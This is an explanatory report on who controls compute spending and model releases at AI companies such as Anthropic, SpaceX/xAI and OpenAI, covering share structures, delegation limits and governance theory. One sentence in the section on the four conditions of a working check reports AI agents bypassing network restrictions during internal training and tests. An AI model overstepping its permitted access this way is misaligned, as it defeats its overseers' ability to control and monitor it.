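# One-person and small-group control of AI spending and releases, and the checks on it

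## What it means for one person to control AI money and releases

The companies that build the most capable AI models regularly decide how much money to commit to compute (the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run models) and when to release a model to people outside the company. Both kinds of decision have very large consequences. In several of these companies, one person or a small group can make both. That person is usually the chief executive and often a founder. Their control may rest on votes, on spending powers that the directors have delegated, or on nobody else knowing enough to object. Since Adam Smith, economists and lawyers have studied the general problem of how to check managers who take risks with other people's money.

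Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has agreed to pay SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, up to $120.5 billion for computing capacity under agreements that run into 2029. According to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026), the payments will reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity. Neither side can cancel before early 2027, but after that either can leave on 90 days' notice. Anthropic's directors could have refused the deal, as could any executive whose signature the company's internal rules required. Ordinary shareholders had no such power, because companies do not normally put supply contracts to a shareholder vote.

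Under Anthropic's published safety policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement on whether a new Claude model's risk assessment and release plan are adequate (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*). Either could presumably refuse to approve a release. It is harder to tell whether the board could intervene in an ordinary release. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, found no clear answer in the company's prospectus, and a law professor he interviewed had seen no explicit rule that such decisions go to the directors.

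The SpaceX contract is only part of Anthropic's spending commitments. In *Future in motion*, Muppidi and Huang put its commitments to computing power and chips at $895.4 billion through 2045, most of it under contracts the company cannot back out of. About half of the long-term commitments fall due by 2030, and revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Commitments far exceed spending because suppliers want orders years before anyone knows what customers will use. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has made similar commitments, including $100 billion to Amazon over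 eight years, Jacobs reported in *OpenAI lands record $110 billion investment backed by Nvidia, Amazon, and SoftBank*.

### How a decision passes through a company

Shareholders own a company, but the board of directors they elect has the legal power to manage it. The board appoints a chief executive to do most of the managing. Shareholders generally also vote on a few other matters, such as the choice of auditor, mergers and new issues of stock. *The Separation of Ownership and Control* (Marks, 1999) describes them as having "little or no direct control" over everything else.

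A person who delegates authority lets someone else make a decision but keeps the right to review it or take it back. Companies usually write delegations down as a schedule of limits. A department head may sign contracts up to one amount, the chief executive may sign up to a larger one, and the directors vote on anything above that. The people who need more chips therefore send a request up until it reaches someone whose limit covers it, and an instruction to sign comes back down. The request may never reach the directors if the board has set the chief executive's limit very high, or has approved a general plan and left the individual contracts to management.

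A controlling shareholder is a shareholder, or a group of shareholders acting together, with enough votes to elect most of the board. Some founders gain this control through super-voting shares, which carry more votes than ordinary shares. If the controlling shareholder is also the chief executive, the directors who review the chief executive's proposals owe their seats to that same person.

Anthropic divides control between its founders and a trust. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single share, held jointly by the seven founders, with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Four of the seven can decide an ordinary question. But the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees with no financial stake, elects and removes a majority of the directors. This gives the trust indirect power over the chief executive, but, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust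 Fire The CEO?* points out, nothing in the prospectus lets it dismiss him directly.

### Separating the proposer from the approver

The standard account of why companies arrange approvals this way is Fama and Jensen's *Separation of Ownership and Control* (1983), which divides any decision into four steps. Initiation is drafting a proposal, ratification is choosing which proposals go ahead, implementation is carrying out the chosen proposals, and monitoring is measuring how the people responsible performed and rewarding them accordingly. Fama and Jensen call initiation and implementation "decision management", because the same people tend to do both, and they call ratification and monitoring "decision control".

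Their central claim is that when the people who make an organisation's important decisions do not bear a major share of the financial consequences, the organisation survives by having different people manage and control the same decision. A shopkeeper who orders too much stock pays for the mistake and needs no one to approve the order, but a manager who orders too much with investors' money loses little, so investors will want somebody else to approve it. Accountants apply the same idea on a small scale when they recommend that whoever sends out the bills should not also record the payments.

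Fama and Jensen argue that some firms do not need this separation. In what they call a noncomplex organisation, one or a few people hold the detailed knowledge that decisions require, and that knowledge is hard to pass on. It is efficient for those people to both propose and approve decisions, provided that they also own most of the firm. A young start-up often fits this description, but a large AI company does not fit it well. Knowledge of chips, finance, security and model behaviour is spread among many specialists, and much of the money comes from outside. Muppidi and Huang report that Anthropic's share offering could raise $100 billion and that the company raised $63 billion of debt in a single week. The founders own valuable stock, but they would bear only part of the loss if the investment in compute failed.

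The evidence for the theory is a comparison of organisational forms. Large corporations, big law and accounting partnerships, mutual funds and nonprofits differ in almost every other way, yet all of them place a board or something like one above their managers. The pattern is real, but the argument relies on these forms having survived for decades, and frontier AI companies have not existed long enough for competition to eliminate the badly governed ones. The theory also covers only losses to investors, a narrower gap that matters more for releases than for contracts. When a model helps someone attack a hospital's computers, the hospital bears the loss, and no shareholder has a matching reason to insist on a second opinion.

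Fama and Jensen also worry little about dominant chief executives. They accept that dominance sometimes means the separation has broken down, but they expect that more often the executive is good at working with the company's controls. They also note that boards do remove executives who had seemed impossible to remove. Outsiders cannot easily tell the two situations apart, because in both the board keeps approving what the chief executive proposes.

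### Authority on paper and authority in fact

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains why a board with every legal power might still approve everything. It distinguishes formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision and depends on who has the information.

In their model a superior and a subordinate face a set of projects that look alike until somebody investigates, and at least one of the projects would be disastrous. The superior's effort gives her a probability E of learning what every project is worth. The subordinate's effort gives him a probability e. If the superior is informed, she picks her favourite, which is worth B to her. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his own favourite, which is worth αB to her on average, where α is a number between zero and one that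 measures how closely their interests coincide. She accepts it. Refusing would leave her with nothing, and choosing blindly might land her with the disaster. Her expected payoff is

EB + (1 − E)eαB,

less the cost of her investigation. She has kept the right to decide throughout, yet his choice prevails with probability (1 − E)e. Suppose, for illustration, that directors can get to the bottom of one proposal in ten and the chief executive of nine in ten. The chief executive's preference then goes through 81% of the time and the directors' own preference 10% of the time. In the remaining cases nobody knows enough to act.

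The superior keeps investigating until the burden of becoming slightly more certain equals (1 − eα)B, which shrinks as e or α grows. The abler and more trusted the subordinate, the less the superior gains by checking him, so directors who ask a brilliant founder few questions may be acting sensibly. But Aghion and Tirole treat α as known, whereas a real board has to guess it, and a board that guesses too high will check too little to discover its error. The model also assumes that the subordinate's preferred proposal always does the superior some good. If a proposal might do serious harm, approving it unread is no longer the safe choice.

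A lack of time has much the same effect as a lack of information. Aghion and Tirole show that the sooner a product will become obsolete, the less thoroughly a superior investigates before deciding, and that she approves without investigating if she trusts the subordinate enough. This applies to an AI model that rivals may overtake within months. They also observe that directors who wait for the finished annual report before getting involved usually have to accept it. Reversing a decision later is a partial substitute for approving it beforehand, but only when the loss avoided exceeds the cost of reversal. If nobody can cancel a contract, that cost is close to the full price.

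### One release, seen both ways

In the initiation stage of a Claude release, staff prepare the model and a group called the Frontier Red Team examines whether it could help cyberattackers. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then ratify the release. The chief executive's organisation carries it out, and a board committee on safety and risk helps to oversee the whole process. The chief executive therefore has both of the roles that Fama and Jensen separate, as head of the people who propose the release and as one of the two who approve it. How much the Responsible Scaling Officer's approval adds depends on whether the officer can still refuse after the chief executive has approved.

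The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust both have to explicitly approve the company's Risk Report only if the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that the model adds relatively little to the risks other companies' systems already pose. This separates proposer from approver on paper, but Aghion and Tirole's question is what the directors and trustees can find out beyond the report. A chief executive with no time to study the test results also depends on whoever summarised them, and that person then holds some of the real authority over the release. Saying that the chief executive decides describes only formal authority, and it can overstate one person's control as easily as the existence of a board can understate it.

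Delegation becomes unchecked when no one uses the right to review, so that the proposer and the approver are in effect the same person. A low number of refusals does not prove that this has happened. A superior may deliberately leave small matters alone and intervene only in large ones, which Aghion and Tirole distinguish from rubber-stamping. Subordinates may also drop proposals they expect to lose. Whether the reviewer examined the proposals, and whether any changed as a result, is better evidence.

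### Why companies concentrate decisions

Concentrated control has real advantages, most obviously speed. In late 2025 Anthropic was running short of computing power, and a company that needed a committee to approve each of dozens of contracts might have lost capacity to a faster buyer. Chips, training plans and product launches also depend on one another, and someone who sees all of them can make choices that fit together. Aghion and Tirole argue that people work harder to develop proposals when they do not expect a superior to overrule them, and that where their interests diverge, they may share less of what they know with a superior who can overrule them.

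A single decider is also easier to hold responsible. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) criticizes AI companies' present arrangements but still calls for a named person to be responsible for every consequential decision, because responsibility tends to get lost in committees. It also proposes giving someone else the power to challenge and stop that person's decision.

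Founders also claim that control protects them from investors who would push for a release too early. In its filing, Anthropic calls its founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, and the company delayed training a powerful model over security concerns. But this control also protects a leader who is wrong. The Straits Times also cites Meta, which agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over children's safety after years of resisting shareholders who tried to raise the issue.

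### Four conditions of a working check

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the power to stop an AI system offers little protection unless the people who hold it have information, authority, independence and time. They draw on practice in fields such as banking and aviation, and acknowledge that no theory proves their proposals would work. The four conditions can still be used to test any check on spending or releases.

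Information means the checker can learn what the proposer knows from someone other than the proposer. Fama and Jensen expect a good board to question lower-level managers about their superiors, and to protect senior managers from reprisals by requiring the board's consent to dismiss them.

Authority means the power to refuse, not just to advise. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, but the chief executive or someone he designates decides. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can still halt a release.

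A checker is independent if they could refuse without losing their job, pay or seat. Independence depends on less formal ties as well as votes. For example, a director whom the chief executive cannot remove may still hold shares whose value depends on the launch.

The last condition, time, limits the other three, because knowledge and power are of little use once the contract is binding or the model has been released. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, bypassed network restrictions during internal training and tests. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

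Delaying a release also costs money, which ties release decisions to spending decisions. Sharma proposes that the finance chief work out how a 90-day delay would affect cash, customers and pay before a board approves a launch. At full delivery, Anthropic's SpaceX payments alone would come to about $9.3 billion over 90 days, whether or not it released the model.

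## How share structures put founders beyond removal

A board of directors can normally dismiss a chief executive by majority vote. A founder can prevent this without owning most of the company. Shares with extra votes let him choose the directors, and a clause in the charter, the document that sets a company's basic rules, can take the decision to dismiss him away from the board. Elon Musk has both protections at SpaceX, which became an AI company as well as a rocket company in February 2026, when it acquired xAI, his AI developer and the maker of the Grok models.

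### The arithmetic of extra votes

Suppose a company has two classes of shares with equal claims on its profits. Each share in one class carries k votes, and each share in the other carries one. Lawyers call this a dual-class company. If the high-vote class makes up a fraction h of all the shares, it casts kh votes for every 1 − h votes cast by the rest. Someone who owns the whole high-vote class therefore has a majority when kh > 1 − h, or

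h > 1/(k + 1).

When every share has one vote, a founder needs more than half the shares to hold a majority of the votes. If the founder's shares carry ten votes each and all others carry one, the founder needs only about 9.1% of the shares, or 4.8% with twenty votes each. A founder with 1 million ten-vote shares keeps a majority until the company has issued 10 million one-vote shares, so the company can raise a lot of money from the public before the founder's control is in danger.

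If one person holds all of a company's high-vote shares and every other share carries one vote, that person's share of the total vote is kh/(1 + (k − 1)h), where k is the number of votes per high-vote share and h is the fraction of all shares that are high-vote. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, owns nearly all of its ten-vote shares, which made up about 13.5% of the company in 2025. The formula gives him about 61% of the votes.

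Alphabet, Google's parent company, also has ten-vote shares, as well as non-voting shares that it can issue in any number without diluting anyone's control. But its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together held only slightly more than half of the votes in 2025, and neither is the chief executive. If they agreed, they could have the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, removed. At Meta, only the directors could remove Zuckerberg, and they would have to act before he replaced them.

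### Musk's votes at SpaceX

SpaceX sold one-vote class A shares to the public in June 2026, while Musk kept ten-vote class B shares. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), he holds 93.6% of class B, counting options he could exercise within 60 days. On the same basis, he had 85.1% of all votes before the listing and 84.4% after it. The document's cover gives the later figure as 82.4%, apparently because it leaves out the options and uses an earlier share count. SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026) gives 83.6%, but he has a large majority on any of these counts. The new shares, worth $75 billion at the expected price, carried about 0.9% of the votes.

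Musk also owns about 46% of the company's shares, based on the filing's figures. That includes 1.3 billion class B shares that he can already vote but that become fully his only if SpaceX meets goals that include a colony of a million people on Mars. These shares carry about a fifth of all the votes in the company, while all the class A shares together carry about 12%.

SpaceX's charter also lets class B holders, voting separately, elect 51% of the directors, and only a majority of class B can remove Musk as a director, chairman or chief executive. Even a unanimous SpaceX board therefore could not dismiss him, whereas Meta's board can dismiss its chief executive. Fortune (2026) reported a letter in which pension funds objected that, as a matter of mathematics, Musk can be fired only if he votes against himself.

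Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel, who study corporate governance, are more concerned about the future. Mint's report on Musk's power at SpaceX quotes their argument that he could sell much of his stake and keep control, and that even if he is the best person to lead the company now, he may not always be. A class B share turns into a class A share when its owner sells it, but the share counts show that Musk has so many class B shares that he could sell three quarters of his holding and still cast a majority of all votes, while owning about 11.5% of the company.

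Musk would keep control of the separate class vote even longer. Other people hold about 384 million class B shares, so he could choose most of the directors and block his own removal as long as he held more than that, or about 3% of the company. This assumes that the others keep their class B shares and that SpaceX issues no more. The shares he has not yet earned would be enough on their own. He can also pass class B shares to relatives with the extra votes intact, so the control could continue after his death.

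### What SpaceX's other shareholders can do

Stock exchanges normally require a listed company to have a majority of independent directors, and to let independent directors set executives' pay and nominate new board members. Nasdaq exempts controlled companies, where a single holder or group has more than half of the votes for directors, from these rules. SpaceX has claimed this status, but Dastin, Kerber and Wang reported that it still needs an audit committee made up entirely of independent directors. Only 3% to 4% of companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of US stocks, have boards with a majority of insiders. Controlled companies do not have to use the exemption, and most of Meta's directors, for example, are independent.

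Subsidiaries of xAI lease computing equipment from Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm whose founder and chief executive, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board. The three leases in SpaceX's filing provide for payments of about $20.2 billion. Under a policy that took effect when SpaceX listed, its audit committee must approve or reject such deals, and a member with an interest in a deal cannot take part. But the subsidiaries signed these leases before the policy existed.

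Shareholders who think that directors approved a bad deal can sometimes bring a derivative suit, in which they sue on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, lets a listed company require that the shareholders bringing such a suit together own a minimum stake. The company can set that minimum as high as 3% of its shares, and SpaceX chose 3%, which is worth about $53 billion at the expected listing price. At Tesla, Musk's car company, an investor with nine shares sued over his 2018 pay package and persuaded a Delaware court to cancel it, although Musk won it back on appeal. Tesla has since moved to Texas and adopted its own limits on these suits. Apart from Musk, the only holder above 3% in SpaceX's ownership table is the group of Valor funds that Gracias runs, though the table would not show an outside investor with less than 5%.

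The 3% rule does not apply to suits that shareholders bring for their own losses, such as a claim that the company misled them when they bought. SpaceX's bylaws restrict these suits by sending nearly all shareholder disputes to the Texas Business Court, waiving the right to a jury and forbidding class actions unless the company agrees to one. An investor with a small loss would therefore have to sue alone, which would usually cost more than the loss. Under the filing, the ban on class actions applies both in court and in arbitration, which is a fallback for cases that a court refuses to transfer to the Business Court. Mint had attributed the ban to an arbitration requirement.

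A shareholder who reaches court must rebut Texas law's presumption that the directors acted in good faith and on an informed basis. The shareholder must also prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers. Proving that the directors were careless in deciding to spend $20 billion on chips would not be enough.

SpaceX's other shareholders will also struggle to put a question to a vote. To make a proposal, a shareholder must hold $1 million of stock or 3% of the voting shares for at least six months, and must solicit the holders of at least 67% of the votes. No one can reach 67% without soliciting Musk. Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, said SpaceX was "closing off every possible avenue for shareholders to have any influence at all".

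Shareholders who cannot remove a founder can still sell their shares, but many will not. Gill Whitehead, a policy fellow at the Oxford Internet Institute, pointed out in Mint that Nasdaq now lets a very large company into its main index after 15 trading days instead of three months. Funds that track the index then have to buy the stock whatever they think of the company's governance, which weakens the bargaining position of investors who might have demanded changes.

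### Anthropic's two special shares

Anthropic's founders have less control than Musk, and they have to share it. They jointly hold one Class F share, which, unlike a ten-vote share, keeps 50.1% of the general vote however many shares Anthropic issues. Their votes do not depend on how much of the company they own, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. At the listing in November 2026, the Class F share equalled more than 7 billion ordinary votes. Anthropic and some of its existing holders sold 980 million shares for $83 each, and these carry between 6% and 7% of the general vote (Anthropic, 2026).

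Each of the seven founders also has about 1.6% of the total vote through ordinary shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Together they can cast about 61% of the votes. They own about 10% of the company, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026). Amazon and Google, two of the company's largest investors, have little say in comparison. Class N shares, created mainly for strategic business partners, normally carry no votes.

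Four of the seven founders must agree on how to vote the Class F share, so Dario Amodei, the chief executive, cannot control it alone. He has one vote, as does his sister Daniela, who is president and chairs the board. A founder who quits, dies, sells too many shares or is removed for cause can lose their place in the group. As the group shrinks, fewer people are needed for a majority, and if only three members remained, two of them could cast 50.1% of the votes. The extra votes start to expire only when two or fewer founders or their successors remain, The Straits Times reported.

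The founders' votes decide shareholder proposals and the election of three of the seven directors. They can also make an unwanted takeover very difficult. But the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and removes the other four directors through its single Class T share, which generally has no vote on anything else.

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains how the trust works. Its authors, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, are lawyers who helped design it. Most trusts hold property for particular people, but this is a purpose trust, a form that Delaware law permits. The trustees must use their powers to advance Anthropic's mission of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit while the company also pursues profit. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and those in office choose their successors. Trustees serve one-year terms and must consult the directors and the chief executive about appointments.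 They can ask the company for information and are entitled to advance notice of some major decisions, but the company may withhold information for reasons such as protecting customers' confidential information.

The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive itself. The trustees would have to persuade the four directors they elect to do it, or replace any who refused. Dario and Daniela Amodei hold two of the other three seats, so all four would probably have to agree unless the remaining director joined them. Determined trustees could do this, but they would first need to know that something was wrong, and much of what they know comes from the company. The trust can also influence a particular contract or release only through the directors, who may not see it until the chief executive has acted.

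Other people can overrule the trustees too. In the original 2023 design, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. Morley and his co-authors present this as a safeguard for investors. Whitehead saw it as a reason to think that the founders, Amazon and Google had the final say. She was writing before Anthropic published its present share classes, and her point about Amazon and Google now looks weaker. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the newer filing that the founders can overrule the trust if Anthropic's employees, who have a class of shares with votes only on limited matters, side with them. On Mowshowitz's reading, the trust can remove a chief executive who has lost the support of the other founders or the staff, but may not be able to remove one who has kept both.

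Anthropic is also a controlled company, because the trust elects most of its board. It has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that nominates directors, according to KSL. All members of its audit and pay committees are independent, as are most of its directors, Financial Express reported. The exemption therefore matters less at Anthropic than at SpaceX, although it is odd for the chief executive's sister to help choose directors.

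### What happened at other dual-class companies

Economists have studied whether insiders with many votes and little equity spend money badly. The concern follows from Fama and Jensen's argument about separating the people who propose projects from those who approve them. An insider with 60% of the votes and 10% of the shares can approve a project alone but bears only a tenth of the loss if it fails.

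In *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (2009), Masulis, Wang and Xie studied US dual-class companies from the 1990s and early 2000s. They measured the gap between insiders' share of the votes and their share of the equity, and compared it with how the stock market valued the companies' cash and spending. If investors trust managers, an extra dollar of cash should add about a dollar to a company's market value. They found that where the gap was wider, cash was worth less to outside shareholders, large capital expenditures added less value, chief executives were paid more, and managers more often made acquisitions that reduced shareholders' wealth.

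The result for capital expenditure is the most relevant to AI, since data centres are among the world's largest capital projects. Musk does fairly well on this measure, because his share of the votes exceeds his share of the equity by less than 40 percentage points, compared with more than 45 for Zuckerberg and about 50 for Anthropic's founders as a group. He has more power than any of the others, but he would also lose the most from a bad investment. The measure does not reflect that Anthropic's founders must agree among themselves and do not choose most of the board.

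Extra votes seem to do less harm when a company is young. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2018) found that dual-class companies tended to have higher valuations when they listed than similar companies with one class of shares, but that the advantage disappeared within about a decade. This would make sense if a founder's vision is most valuable early on, and if founders gradually sell their shares while keeping their votes.

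Robert Jackson, then a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, found a similar pattern in 2018. He examined 157 dual-class listings from the previous 15 years, of which 71 had a sunset clause, which eventually ends the extra votes. Companies with and without these clauses had similar valuations shortly after listing. Seven or more years later, companies without one traded at a significant discount to those with one.

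None of these studies assigned share structures at random. Founders who accept a sunset clause may differ from those who refuse one, and insiders may be more likely to keep their votes at companies that investors already distrust. The samples also include no company much like one that commits hundreds of billions of dollars to computing power before it has a long record of profit. The studies give good reason to expect founder control to become more costly as a company ages, but they can't be used to estimate how costly it will be at SpaceX or Anthropic.

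### The case for founder control

Defenders of founder control argue that investors would otherwise force a company to chase short-term profits. SpaceX's prospectus calls Musk a driving force behind its growth, and some of its investors told a reporter that they did not mind his control because it aligned his interests with theirs. Whitehead, who criticizes these structures, accepts part of the argument. She notes that most of the banks that failed in the global financial crisis had met the criteria for good governance on paper, so an independent board does not guarantee good decisions. The higher valuations of young dual-class companies also suggest that investors see some value in leaving a founder alone, at least for a while.

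AI companies add that outside pressure could make them abandon their missions. At Anthropic's listing, Dario Amodei promised that "we will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026). Anthropic points to products it chose not to build, such as image and video generators, and to its limits on access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually skilled at cybersecurity. These choices may well have cost it money. But Anthropic made them before it went public, so they are better evidence of what its founders want to do with a permanent majority of the votes than of whether they needed one.

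Studies of stock prices are a poor test of this argument, because a company's valuation falls whether its founder gives up profits to make AI safer or wastes the money. A discount might therefore mean that the structure is working as its defenders intended. But the same voting control would also let a founder rush out a dangerous model.

In 2025 Musk told Tesla's investors that he wanted enough control to steer the company well, but "not so much control that I can't be thrown out if I go crazy". That is a reasonable limit, but SpaceX's structure exceeds it because he controls the vote that could remove him. Anthropic's structure comes closer to meeting it, since the trustees have no financial stake in the company and can change most of the board.

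Institutional investors led by public pension funds want a time limit on extra votes, and the evidence on older companies supports them. But at a company with a mission, a time limit alone would hand the founders' power to shareholders, who may care mainly about profit. Anthropic has tried to avoid this by leaving the trust in place after the founders' votes expire. Whether this works would depend heavily on the trustees, who currently include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

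## How AI spending is committed and who can refuse it

Shareholders rarely vote on compute contracts, so a founder's votes affect these contracts mainly through the election of directors. Whether anyone else can refuse a contract depends on the company's approval rules and on how early the people with a veto hear about it.

### From request to signature

A large contract usually starts with a forecast. Research leaders estimate what the next models will need, product leaders estimate customer demand, and an infrastructure team uses both estimates to calculate how many chips and how much electricity the company needs. Executives negotiate price, delivery dates and cancellation terms with suppliers. Finance staff work out whether the company can pay, lawyers review the draft, and the proposal goes to whoever has the authority to approve a contract of that size and length.

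AI companies do not generally publish these limits. Carbon Revolution's *Authority Levels and Delegation Policy* (2021) is a complete schedule from a much smaller public company, an Australian maker of carbon-fibre car wheels. Its main contract limits, in Australian dollars, were as follows.

| Type of contract | Finance chief may approve | Chief executive may approve | Board must approve |
|---|---|---|---|
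| Production materials | Up to $1 million and 1 year | Up to $2 million and 2 years | $2 million or more, or 2 years or more |
| Contracts for an approved project | Up to $150,000 and 3 years | Up to $2 million and 5 years | $2 million or more, or 5 years or more |
| Other contracts | Up to $100,000 and 3 years | Up to $250,000 and 5 years | $250,000 or more, or 5 years or more |

The chief executive has to stay within both the money limit and the time limit, so a contract within the money limit still goes to the directors if it exceeds the time limit. An extension counts as a new contract. Nobody may approve a deal in which they have a conflict of interest.

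The board's earlier decisions also change what the chief executive can do alone. Carbon Revolution's chief executive could approve a project of up to $500,000 if it was in the budget, but only $100,000 if it was not. Once a project had approval, he could authorise equipment purchases of any value within it. Directors who approve a budget with a very large line for compute may therefore have made their main decision before they see any contract.

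TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, involves its directors more directly. Under TSMC's *Procedures for Acquisition or Disposal of Assets* (2026), the board approves equipment purchases. At one meeting in February 2025, the directors approved about $17.1 billion of capital spending for several purposes, according to TSMC's annual report. But directors who decide on so much at once have to rely heavily on management's summary.

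Signing is the last step, and it requires separate authority from approving the spending. NZ Super Fund's *Delegations Policy*, which governs a New Zealand state investment fund, lets an authorised person sign a document only after someone with the right to incur the commitment has approved it. But a supplier cannot easily see such internal rules, and courts often let outsiders rely on a chief executive's apparent authority. A company may therefore have to honour a contract even if it can discipline the executive who exceeded a limit by agreeing to it.

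OpenAI's contract with Oracle, a cloud computing company, is worth about $300 billion over roughly five years from 2027. Someone who joins OpenAI's board in 2030 can vote to replace the chief executive, but the contract will still bind the company. OpenAI's remaining options will be to renegotiate, resell the capacity or pay to leave.

### Ways past a spending limit

An executive can split one large purchase into several that each fall below the limit. Carbon Revolution forbids this, and TSMC applies several of its thresholds to the combined value of all deals of the same kind with the same party over a year. Neither rule covers a series of similar deals with different suppliers, which is how AI companies normally buy compute. A board that wants to control total spending commitments needs a limit on everything outstanding as well as on each contract.

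Announcing a deal before the directors vote makes it harder for them to refuse. The Decoder reported that Oracle's market value rose by $244 billion after the announcement of its OpenAI agreement, and that shares in AMD, a chipmaker, rose nearly 24% in a day after the announcement of its own. A director who rejected such a deal afterwards would wipe out a partner's gains and publicly embarrass the chief executive. Some companies deliberately allow a milder form of commitment before approval. TSMC's board, for example, can authorise the chairman to buy real estate first and ask for ratification later.

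Non-binding letters of intent can gradually make spending harder to refuse. Suppliers may reserve factory space because of a letter, and developers may borrow to build. The Irish Times' *OpenAI partners amass $100bn debt pile to fund its ambitions* (2025) reported that OpenAI's data-centre partners were on course to take on almost $100 billion in debt. By the time a binding contract reaches the board, refusing it could damage companies that OpenAI depends on.

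But companies do retreat from such letters. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, planned in 2025 to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI under one of them. By early 2026 the plan had become a direct investment of $30 billion, according to *730 Milliarden versprochen, 50 Milliarden Umsatz* (2026), a German analysis of OpenAI's suppliers.

A chief executive can also leave the finance chief out of the negotiations. Directors learn whether the company can afford a contract largely from the finance chief, so leaving her out deprives them of information as well as a possible objection. If she joins after the parties have settled the price and quantity, she can still object, but only to a finished deal. Some companies require both her approval and the chief executive's.

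### What OpenAI committed to

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and a small group of colleagues struck the company's 2025 deals with Nvidia, Oracle, AMD and the chip designer Broadcom. The group included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its finance chief, Sarah Friar. The Financial Times put the deals at as much as $1.5 trillion and reported that the group largely did without OpenAI's bankers and outside lawyers, according to Investing.com's *TSX slides as gold price drops*. Peter Hoeschele, who then led OpenAI's Stargate data-centre programme and reported to Brockman, told Fortune (2025) that Brockman was part of the "secret sauce" that brought the deals together. Avoiding bankers meant that fewer people outside the company examined the terms, but it was not obviously reckless, because bankers often earn their fees only if a deal closes.

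Published totals for OpenAI's commitments range from about $600 billion to the $1.5 trillion mentioned above, mostly because they measure different things. The table compares five other figures, including the lowest.

| Total | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| About $1 trillion | October 2025 | More than 20 gigawatts of capacity, at about $50 billion each |
| About $1.4 trillion | November 2025 | Altman's figure for the next eight years |
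| About $600 billion | February 2026 | OpenAI's target for compute spending by 2030 |
| About $856 billion | July 2026 | Projected spending on compute and infrastructure, 2026 to 2030 |
| More than $730 billion | December 2026 | Contracts with five suppliers, some of them at their maximum value |

AI companies describe the size of their data centres by how much power they can draw, in gigawatts. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. The October total is the number of planned gigawatts multiplied by the estimated cost of building and equipping each one, regardless of who pays. Altman's total covers about 30 gigawatts and a longer period. Much of this capacity was not under firm contract. Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD were to supply chips for 26 gigawatts, but only AMD's 6 gigawatts were covered by a binding agreement, according to *730 Milliarden versprochen, 50 Milliarden Umsatz*.

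OpenAI's December total of $1.4 trillion counts what it has promised Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, CoreWeave and Cerebras. Many of those sums are ceilings, and some of the payments fall after 2030. The February figure of $600 billion covers spending only through 2030, so the drop does not show that anyone refused $800 billion of contracts. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) points out that the July figure may include infrastructure that the February one left out, so the rise to $856 billion does not show that Altman ordered another $256 billion.

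But OpenAI lowered its own forecast of how much cash it would burn between 2026 and 2030, from about $305 billion in May to about $278 billion in July. Stan attributes the difference to partners, who finance much of the construction. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI hands its data centre and compute operation* that Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for a project in Ohio.

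A standard inventory calculation shows why this affects how much a company orders. Let m be the profit lost for each unit of capacity the company lacks, and c the loss on each unit it buys and cannot use. Expected profit is highest when the probability that demand will fall within the company's capacity equals

m/(m + c).

If the two losses are equal, the company should buy enough to meet demand half the time. If partners absorb half the loss on unused capacity, it should buy enough to meet demand two thirds of the time. OpenAI may therefore be acting sensibly in its own interest when it orders more than it and its partners can together afford. Executives and directors who accept the formula can still disagree completely about the demand forecast.

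### The dispute over paying for it

In January 2026 Friar publicly argued for buying more compute, saying that extra capacity would have brought in customers faster. OpenAI's capacity had grown from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, and its annualised revenue from $2 billion to more than $20 billion, according to ITPro's *OpenAI CFO teases new money-making plans as AI giant targets 'practical adoption'*. Capacity and revenue did grow together, but growing demand could also explain why the company kept buying.

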